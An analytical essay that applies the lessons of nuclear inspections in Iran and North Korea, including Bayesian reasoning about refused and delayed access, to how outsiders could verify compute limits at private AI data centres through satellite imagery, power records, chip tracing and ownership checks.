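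Iran also gave a commercial explanation for Varamin, saying the site had extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until the business became unprofitable in 2004. Inspectors found no sodium sulphate. Looking for it was sensible because it tested whether the claimed business had ever existed, and did not depend on finding uranium. Iran answered that the lack of traces "does not necessarily indicate the absence" of the work. That is true, but it would be surprising for an extraction plant to leave no trace of its product.

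In June 2025, a Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, chemicals, food, textiles, tyres and scrap. It did not mention carpet cleaning, but a carpet cleaner could well have worked in such an area, so the two descriptions don't strictly conflict. Iran denied cleaning up the site, and said that a tenant had made minor changes to the land at the landlord's request before handing it back. It blamed the uranium on saboteurs, and said it had no recording of them because it had put up cameras only after the site appeared in the news.

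Iran has some reason to suspect sabotage. Much of the IAEA's information came from Israel, which Iran accuses of attacking its nuclear sites and killing its scientists. But IAEA inspectors took the samples themselves, and sabotage would not explain why containers were leaving before the inspectors arrived. Iran said that moving containers is normal at a scrap store and that it had cut them up on the spot, and it gave the IAEA film of a container being dismantled. The IAEA still judged that the containers had left intact. The IAEA (2025) also reported that its inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin and at a third site, Marivan, in 2020. A saboteur would have had to contaminate several sites, at least one of which Iran had stopped using years earlier.

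At Marivan, a site for testing explosives, buildings came down after the IAEA first asked for access in 2019. Albright and colleagues call this a hasty demolition by Iran. Iran said that scrap metal scavengers had knocked down an abandoned building, and that all the debris was still there when the inspectors came. Scavengers do strip empty buildings, so the timing alone proves little, but it is stronger evidence when considered with the uranium and the changes at the other sites.

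On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for its failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites.

### Gchine, where the paperwork was in order

The cover stories for Turquzabad and Al Hakam were hard to defend because people could compare them with the sites. The story for the Gchine uranium mine in southern Iran was a better cover because the dispute was about ownership. Iran told the IAEA that the mine and its processing plant had always been a civilian project of its atomic energy organisation, which had hired the company Kimia Maadan to build the plant. Iran said the company had financial trouble, stopped work in June 2003 and was struck off the register on 8 June, and it supplied a document as proof.

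In *Gchine Coverup*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) argue that the military had built Gchine to supply uranium for nuclear weapons. They rely on the archive that Israel seized, which includes a record of senior officials deciding to hand the project to the atomic energy organisation, which would then declare it to the IAEA as its own. The handover began on 18 March 2003, the same month that inspectors first got into part of Kalaye.

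The archive also contains a record of the closure of a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz. The typed date is 7 February 2002, but someone has written 8 June 2003, the date Iran gave the IAEA, above it in blue ink. Albright and Burkhard compared the notice's serial number with those on other companies' closure notices and found that it fits the typed date, not the handwritten one. Kimia Maadan's notice was number 40479, and number 40478, which they found in a public database, was dated 7 February 2002. Notices from 8 June 2003 had numbers around 9,100, apparently because the count restarts each Iranian year.

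They write that falsified papers helped to convince many people, "including at the IAEA", that Iran was telling the truth. The evidence for forgery is good but has gaps. They had not seen the document Iran gave the IAEA, and they call Kimia Maadan Natanz only "likely" the same company as the one in Iran's declaration. The papers also reached them through Israel, and Iran dismisses the documents Israel has supplied about other Iranian sites as fabrications. The serial numbers are the strongest part of the argument because anyone can look up the neighbouring notices.

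Most of the five tests would have missed the deception. The equipment fitted the stated business, since Gchine was a uranium mine. A visitor could not have told from the crushers and tanks which part of the government had ordered them. Iran also had no need to keep inspectors out. If Albright and Burkhard are right, officials had settled the story before they presented it, so they had no reason to keep changing it.

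Kimia Maadan itself was the most promising line of inquiry. By Iran's own account, the company had only ever had one project and one customer, and had drawn its core staff from that customer. An honest contractor set up for a single job could fit this description, but it also meant that no independent client could confirm when the company had been working or for whom. Inspectors can rely on a company record from the inspected state only to the extent that they can compare it with something else the state would have found troublesome to alter.

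### Suspicions that inspection did not bear out

In August 1998 American officials disclosed that North Korea was digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, near its nuclear centre at Yongbyon. They suspected it would hold a reactor or a plutonium separation plant. North Korea said the site was for civilian use and asked for $300 million in return for a visit. It agreed to let Americans in after months of talks, during which the United States offered food aid. The visitors who came in May 1999 found empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a separation plant, and that its layout did not suit a plutonium-producing reactor. A second visit a year later found nothing to change that conclusion.

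Kumchang-ri would have failed several of the tests. North Korea gave no convincing account of what the tunnels were for, asked an extraordinary price for access, and held inspectors off for nine months, during which it could have removed equipment. The layout of the tunnels was better evidence than this behaviour, which many people would have taken as near proof, because North Korea could not easily have changed the layout in that time. The visits cleared the site of the specific suspicion but did not show that the civilian explanation was true, and the purpose of the digging remains unknown.

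Kolahdouz, the Tehran complex where press reports had placed secret enrichment, caused much less trouble. Iran said there was no nuclear work there and promptly let inspectors in, in October 2003. They saw no sign of enrichment, and the IAEA did not include Kolahdouz in its list of Iran's breaches five weeks later. In the week of the visit, Iranian officials falsely told inspectors that the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped. A government can lie about one site and tell the truth about another, so inspectors have to judge each explanation on its own evidence.

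### What a refusal is worth

Iran at first refused inspectors at Kalaye, and North Korea did the same at Kumchang-ri, but only Kalaye held what the inspectors were looking for. How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a refusal if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false.

Suppose inspectors have equally good grounds for suspecting each of 2,000 sites, and 200 of them (10%) are illicit. When the inspectors ask to visit, an illicit owner refuses with probability 0.8 and an honest owner with probability 0.3. So 160 illicit owners and 540 honest ones refuse. If an inspector knows only that an owner has refused, the chance that the site is illicit is 160 out of 700, or about 23%.

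The inspectors then offer each of these 700 owners a compromise that protects its secret. Among owners who have already refused once, an illicit one rejects the compromise with probability 0.7 and an honest one with probability 0.05. So 112 illicit owners and 27 honest ones reject it, and the chance that a site is illicit if its owner rejects both requests is 112 in 139, or about 81%. The other 48 illicit owners and 513 honest ones accept, and the chance for their sites falls to 48 in 561, or about 9%.

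The same sum is quicker in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each observation multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

(1/9) × (0.8/0.3) × (0.7/0.05) = 112/27

The refusal multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and the rejected compromise by 14. Rejecting the compromise is stronger evidence because honest owners have many reasons to refuse a first request, such as designs to protect, a cautious lawyer or a customer who insists on secrecy. A good compromise removes most of these reasons, so few honest owners still refuse. An illicit owner still has to refuse, because even the compromise would let the inspectors answer their question. If the compromise leaves commercial secrets exposed, honest owners will reject it too, and the inspectors will learn little from a rejection.

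An owner who refuses at first and then accepts the compromise ends up at about 9%, slightly below the starting 10%. In this example, a company that protects its secrets at first and then negotiates does itself no lasting harm.

The results depend heavily on how strong the suspicion was to begin with:

| Suspicion at the start | After a refusal | After a refusal and a rejected compromise | After a refusal and an accepted compromise |
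|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 27% | 1% |
| 10% | 23% | 81% | 9% |
| 30% | 53% | 94% | 27% |
| 50% | 73% | 97% | 46% |

If inspectors start with a vague tip that implies a 1% chance that an owner is hiding something, almost three in four owners who refuse twice are still honest. If the starting chance is 50%, an owner who accepts the compromise is still nearly as likely as not to be hiding something. The starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as purchases, satellite images or an informant's track record, and two inspectors who disagree about that evidence can both reason correctly and reach very different conclusions.

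Nobody knows how often a refusal of access means that a site's commercial explanation is false. Iran refused access to Kalaye, Varamin and Marivan, and inspectors later found undeclared uranium at all three, but researchers write about such sites because of what inspectors found there. A fair estimate would also need to count the honest owners who refused access and were then forgotten.

Inspectors can add the results of other tests in the same way, but only if each provides new information. A firm with a military customer might refuse a visit, decline to name its secret and turn down a compromise, all because of one clause in its contract. Treating these as three separate pieces of evidence would make the firm look much guiltier than it is. The example's probabilities for the compromise therefore apply only to owners who have already refused.

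### What delay is worth

Delay is weaker evidence of a false explanation than refusal, since ministries and company lawyers are slow even when they have nothing to hide. Delay is more suspicious when the owner loses little by waiting, as at Kalaye, than when waiting holds up the owner's plant, as at Resende.

The greater effect of delay is on what inspectors can learn once they get in. Suppose they sample the sites of the owners with a 23% chance of being illicit and find nothing. If they had come at once, an illicit site might have had a 10% chance of looking clean, against 99% for an honest one, and a clean result would cut the suspicion from 23% to about 3%. If five months of delay and some building work raise the illicit site's chance of looking clean to 50%, the same result cuts the suspicion only to about 13%. These figures are invented too, but they show that an honest owner who delays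 weakens the evidence that could clear it.

Delaying inspectors often fails to protect a guilty owner. Inspectors reached Turquzabad more than four months after Netanyahu's speech, long after Iran had started to empty it, and still found uranium. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in early 2020 and gave way after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution in June. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran had cleaned up Varamin about 16 years earlier, but the samples from there also contained uranium. Delay would be more likely to hide activities that leave less durable traces than uranium dust.

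### Owners who refuse on principle

Some honest owners will reject any compromise. A government may regard inspection as an insult to its sovereignty, and a company may fear that giving way once will lead to more demands. If 30% of the honest owners in the example rejected the compromise, rather than 5%, a rejection would raise the suspicion to only about 41%, rather than 81%. Inspectors therefore need to know how the owner treats other visitors. A company that admits customers, insurers and fire inspectors but turns away a sampling team can't easily claim that it objects to outsiders on principle.

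The current dispute over access in Iran shows how much circumstances matter. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors checked only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

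The IAEA is especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which inspectors should check every month under IAEA guidelines.

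Iran's stated reason is security. In February 2026 it wrote that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 18 February the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation rather than at the site. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In November Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

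The United States, Britain, France and Germany called Iran's refusal "stonewalling", and pointed out that the IAEA saw no technical reason why inspectors could not return. The refusal is poor evidence that Iran is hiding something, though they may be right that it is. Almost any government would hesitate to tell inspectors where its remaining plants are after two bombing campaigns. If a state that was hiding something would refuse in that position with probability 0.95, and an honest one with probability 0.9, a refusal would raise a 10% suspicion to only about 10.5%. The offer of a meeting in Tehran does not change this much, because the design information has to include the plant's location, which Iran would most want to keep from an attacker. The case for suspecting Iran has to rest on its record and on the missing uranium, which is dangerous whatever the reason for the refusal.

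### Owners who learn the tests

A dishonest owner who knows what inspectors look for can prepare for it. Iraq gave Al Hakam a product, and Iran apparently created a paper trail for Gchine. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. An owner who has the questions in advance can keep its story consistent, so consistency is weak evidence that the story is true.

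Such an owner could also name a plausible secret and agree to a compromise. If illicit owners in the example learned to reject the compromise 20% of the time instead of 70%, acceptance would reduce the suspicion only from 23% to 20%.

Inspectors can protect themselves by making sure the compromise includes a real measurement. An illicit owner who agrees to covered machines and a fixed route still faces wipe samples, which can pick up uranium left in a ventilation duct even if the owner knew to expect them. Checks against information held by other people are also hard to prepare for. Iraq could rehearse its scientists, and it sent officials to their interviews to cough or gesture when a scientist said too much, but it could not control what foreign exporters told UNSCOM. Tests that depend on an owner's manner and story will lose value as owners learn them, so inspectors should give them less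 weight over time.

### Suspicion and breach

Even at 81% suspicion, inspectors would be wrong about 27 of the 139 owners in the example. That level of suspicion may justify asking for more samples or taking the matter to the Board, because these steps do an honest owner fairly little harm and can clear it. It would be a poor basis for sanctions and a worse one for an attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain treated Iraq's long record of deception, including Al Hakam, as a reason to believe it still had banned weapons. The teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

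If the owner had a duty to open the site, a refusal can be a breach whatever is inside. For example, the Board found in June 2025 that Iran had broken its agreement by failing to cooperate. It separately found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any.

The IAEA had made the same distinction in November 2003, when it reported Iran's breaches but said there was "no evidence" to date linking the undeclared work to a nuclear weapons programme. It added that, given Iran's past concealment, it would need some time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

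## Checking from outside what a private AI facility does

Enriched uranium has few innocent sources, so traces of it were enough to cast doubt on Iran's account of Kalaye. Computing leaves no such residue. The same chips can train a forbidden AI model one month and choose advertisements the next, and the building looks the same in both cases.

The agreements that would forbid some AI training are so far only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training runs, the long calculations that produce a model, above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

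Private ownership is also less informative here than it was in Iran, because a company that calls its data centre private is usually telling the truth. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

An AI company could admit to running a large data centre but misdescribe what it does there, as Iran did with the work at Kalaye. For example, it could falsely say that it only rents out chips to ordinary customers.

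Inspectors therefore have to establish whether a large computing site exists, who controls it, and what it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between undeclared computing clusters and false accounts of declared ones.

The capacity of a site is more certain than who owns its chips, and who uses them is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public database, lists the site's capacity as 199,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It lists Google as the owner of the chips and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as the user.

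### Finding a large computing site

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI site needs a lot of power and a lot of cooling. Much of the equipment for both stands outdoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst looks for cooling towers with large round fans, boxy chillers, substations, and rows of backup generators along the walls. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

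Outsiders have located a large share of the world's AI computing this way. In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two months later the group published an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, so the method can also be used in countries where companies publish less. But Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports before checking imagery and permits. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres in imagery without such leads, because even very large ones may look too much like other industrial buildings.

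Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images of buildings. In a test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The two views are compatible, since recognising data centres in a test sample is easier than searching a whole country, where every false alarm could use up an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis.

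Below that size the signs fade quickly:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Seen from above | Seen in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | A load comparable to heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | One of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
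| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | One of somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large shops and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a unit the size of a 12-metre container | One of millions of businesses |

These signs apply only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is, inspectors cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider it easier to hide a data center in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed.

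Heat imagery could help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Most offices warm up and cool down with the working day. The Federation of American Scientists left heat imagery for future research, but noted that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out details 3.5 metres across. That is fine enough to tell one building from its neighbours.

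Electricity records offer a separate check, if the utility cooperates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that governments could share these records more readily than most intelligence because they are less sensitive. Satellite images can also show the transmission lines that a very large site needs. But other large electricity users look similar. The American energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW, and aluminium smelters use comparable amounts. Inspectors might have to rule out such sites one at a time.

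### Comparing statements with imagery

The Federation of American Scientists checked imagery of two sites against what companies and public bodies had said about them. One was a data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, with a planned capacity of 100 MW. The other was the Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground at Ajman. A satellite image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be only nearing completion in August.

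The April image alone would leave 18 days for the work, which is very little time but does not quite contradict Khazna's statement. The later images make the case for a contradiction much stronger. The study acknowledges that Khazna may also have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

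This was most likely marketing, and builders are often late, but the comparison shows that an outsider can catch a false statement about progress within a few months, using mostly free images. However, nobody could have told from a May 2024 image, taken before the announcement, that a data centre was coming. It showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units.

At Memphis, the study mostly compared imagery with permits and figures from the local utility. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A third substation appeared in later images and was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's statements supported this and put the total at 300 MW.

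Epoch AI had estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW by counting its cooling equipment. The published figure falls inside that range, but at 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, the range corresponds to anything from about 150,000 to 385,000 chips. That is too wide for an inspector to tell whether xAI had 50,000 more chips than it declared.

Imagery gave more precise information about the gas turbines that powered part of the site. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. Because turbines stand outdoors, anyone with a picture can count them and compare the total with the permit, whereas an analyst checking a limit on training runs has nothing similar to count.

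Both companies said openly that they were building data centres, and the study did not test what either site would run. Imagery is also more useful during construction than afterwards. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of computers the hall will hold. Once the site is working, the main visible change may be the number of cars outside. If suspicion arises only after that, analysts will depend on whatever pictures someone happened to take earlier.

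### Following the chips

Inspectors can also trace where AI chips went, much as UNSCOM used exporters' records to check Iraq's purchases for Al Hakam. The AI chip trade suits this approach even better, since very few companies make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce them, and think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They also note that developers can train a model across several data centres, so the size of one building may not reveal the size of the project.

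According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who used Epoch AI's data, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

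The last step is a judgement, because nobody has gone through the 4.5 million chips and found a million missing. The limit is also very loose. A cluster of a million H100s would need around 1,300 MW, more than four times the published figure for Memphis, so its power supply would probably reveal it long before the sales records did. The limit gives almost no reassurance about smaller sites, because a million chips could fill 50 sites with 20,000 each.

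Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips mainly when the manufacturer records the revenue, which may be when it delivers them to a firm that assembles servers. The final customer can be another company in another country. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. Customs records could fill part of the gap by showing when a shipment crossed a border and who received it, but they are unreliable for smuggled chips, which aren't declared accurately.

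The draft treaty would let international inspectors spot-check samples of sales data, so sellers would not have to hand over their full customer lists. Suppliers of other equipment could also help, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips, as Baker and colleagues note. For example, a manufacturer that had delivered dozens of industrial chillers to a supposed furniture warehouse would have the invoices and no reason to think they were secret.

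### Who controls the site

The building and the chips at an AI facility may belong to different companies, and a third may be using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing capacity from the cloud companies that own it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Developers and outside investors also share ownership through joint ventures and special-purpose companies, as at some of xAI's data centres. AI companies often use chains of holding companies simply to borrow several billion dollars, so such a chain is weaker evidence of concealment than it might be in another industry.

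Company registers, loan documents and property records can show who owns what on paper. Financial records are harder to keep consistent with a false story because AI computing is expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $900 million, and whoever lent or invested that money would expect a return. Baker and colleagues suggest audits to check whether an organisation's cash flows are consistent. They treat audits as supplementary evidence because an owner can forge documents, though forgery is riskier if employees can report it.

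Establishing that a government stands behind a private company is harder. The ties that Kalaye Electric and Kimia Maadan, the Gchine contractor, had to the Iranian state suggest where to look. Inspectors at an AI company could ask:

- whether its directors or senior engineers came from a ministry, the armed forces or a state laboratory, and whether they still answer to it
- who guaranteed its loans, and whether a commercial lender would have accepted the terms
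- whether it pays a normal price for its land and electricity
- whether it has any substantial customer apart from the state.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Governments subsidise data centres to attract investment, and they also buy a lot of cloud computing. A subsidy shows that the state supports the company, but it does not show control, which means that officials can decide what the chips run or who may enter the building. Nationality is an even weaker sign. Epoch AI's category for China covers companies based there, and the group warns that it does not mean government ownership.

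Baker and colleagues propose a way to assign responsibility without proving who gave the orders. An agreement could require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice before international inspectors did. If a government failed to report a large violation on its territory, that would count as a sign of complicity. This would avoid a long argument about shareholdings. The rule could punish a government that was merely inattentive, so it would work best for sites too large for a competent regulator to overlook.

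An AI agreement could follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty's example and cover all large-scale computing in a country, whoever owns it. Inspectors could then check a site without first establishing whether the state controls it. They would need to investigate state control only to decide whom to hold responsible.

### What the site is running

Satellite images don't show what a facility is computing, and its total electricity use reveals little about it. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw might help distinguish training models from everyday use, but that they are too coarse to check most detailed rules. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to be hard to rely on against a well-resourced state. Inspectors working from outside mostly have to depend on information from people who know what the facility does.

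A genuine cloud company has paying customers who can say how much computing they bought, and inspectors can compare these accounts with the site's capacity. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the stated use makes sense for the organisation. If a major AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations, inspectors would want to see the resulting forecasts.

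Public estimates of AI chip use cover only whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five leading developers. These could reveal that one of the five has far more computing power than its known products need, but not which building is doing the extra work. They would not help with any other company.

A facility's staff can know much more about what it does than outside observers can, and large groups find it hard to keep a secret. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial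 rewards, with questions limited to an agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

It is unclear how well inspectors could rely on insiders to report a violation. That depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are to those who ordered it. Fewer people may know as AI takes over more of the research. Employees of a cloud company may also not know what a customer is computing, because the company has promised the customer not to look. An electrician could tell inspectors that a supposed warehouse is full of computers, but probably not whether they are training a forbidden model.

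### A warehouse that draws 26 megawatts

Suppose a company has registered a building as a warehouse, and electricity records show that it draws 26 MW day and night. Scher and Thiergart give the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 MW. The amount of computing follows in a few steps:

- 26 MW is a fifth of 130 MW, so it could power about 20,000 H100s.
- An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Together, the chips could perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ a second.
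- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the rated speed, the total is about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the building could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power that the computers use, according to Epoch AI. If the 26 MW includes those overheads, the building holds only about 13,000 to 17,000 H100s. Newer chips would raise the estimate, since they do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. At that efficiency, the warehouse could hold 40,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, even after allowing for overheads. It could therefore plausibly perform between about 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

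Whether that would break an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit:

| Proposed limit on a training run | Time for 20,000 H100s to reach it at 40% use |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 15 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 4 years |

The electricity reading of 26 MW, roughly the average use of 24,000 American homes, is far more than a building full of boxes needs for lighting, so the company's description is false or badly incomplete. The reading also rules out the building having completed a run of 10²⁷ operations by itself in the 90 days. Even 50,000 H100-equivalents working without pause at their full 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed, would reach only about 8 × 10²⁶. Inspectors would still have to ask whether the building was working together with others.

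A power reading can't show that a building contains AI chips, because a cryptocurrency mine or some factories could draw the same power. Sales records or a look at the cooling equipment might narrow down what the building is used for.

If the company then admits that the building is a data centre and says it rents out chips, the electricity reading is little further help. A real commercial cloud with 20,000 H100s would draw the same 26 MW, need the same cooling and buy the same chips, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The false registration counts against the company, but a real cloud firm might also have called its building a warehouse to keep thieves or competitors away.

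Inspectors could learn somewhat more by asking customers how much computing they bought. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If customers confirm buying 30 million, the remaining 13.2 million would be enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% use, which is above a limit of 10²⁵. To rule out a secret run above that limit, customers would have to account for about 36 million chip-hours, or 84% of the total. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to account for more than 98%.

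An honest cloud company might fail this test. Epoch AI reports that data centres use on average only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, so a company could easily have millions of unsold chip-hours. Checking the customers' accounts may not be enough either, since a customer could be training the forbidden model. To learn what the chips did in the unsold hours, or what a customer did with the hours it bought, inspectors would need records or measurements from inside the building.

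## Inspecting a private AI facility without exposing its secrets

As of early December 2026, no international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter an AI company's data centre and collect such records or measurements. Some companies voluntarily let outsiders examine their models.

### Who may examine AI developers now

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company should set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should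 police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Under the accord, a company hires an auditor to assess whether its own safety controls work, which is a different job from a nuclear inspector's. The four commitments don't include searching for data centres the company has not mentioned, or finding out what a cloud firm's customers are training. A company set up to hide a forbidden project would also have little reason to sign the accord.

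Trump had already signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a pre-release review of the most capable models. That review is also voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. One of the four principles in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Burnham's office did not say who would choose the experts or propose letting them enter a site without the owner's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. A British law is further off because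 the government wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer AI models in Europe, but European and national authorities enforce it, and it does not let inspectors from an international body visit data centres around the world. An AI company could therefore turn such inspectors away today without breaking any agreement. The IAEA, by contrast, could take its dispute over Kalaye to its Board.

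### What an inspection treaty might add

The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a right of entry. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, wrote it as an example of how governments could halt work on superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks). They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could keep their large data centres, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

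A member state that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection". An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus, and the host country would then have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the host country and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors.

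A 24-hour wait would be much shorter than the 168 days the IAEA waited for its first sample at Kalaye, but the 24 hours would begin only after the Council had agreed to an inspection. The United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, so an argument like the one over sampling at Kalaye could go on in the Council with no deadline.

The drafters acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but their confidentiality rules conflict. Staff of the new inspection body could examine a company's training code and data only under supervision, with a log of who had seen what. Inspectors at monitored training runs could not take data or storage devices away, and those on challenge inspections would report only what was relevant to the agreement. But companies with monitored training runs would have to give the body copies of their models on request, and the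 body would have to share all the information it received, unfiltered, with the United States and China. Read literally, this includes the models. Iran's safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to pass secrets to other states, and an American developer would probably prefer that rule to one under which its model could go to the Chinese government.

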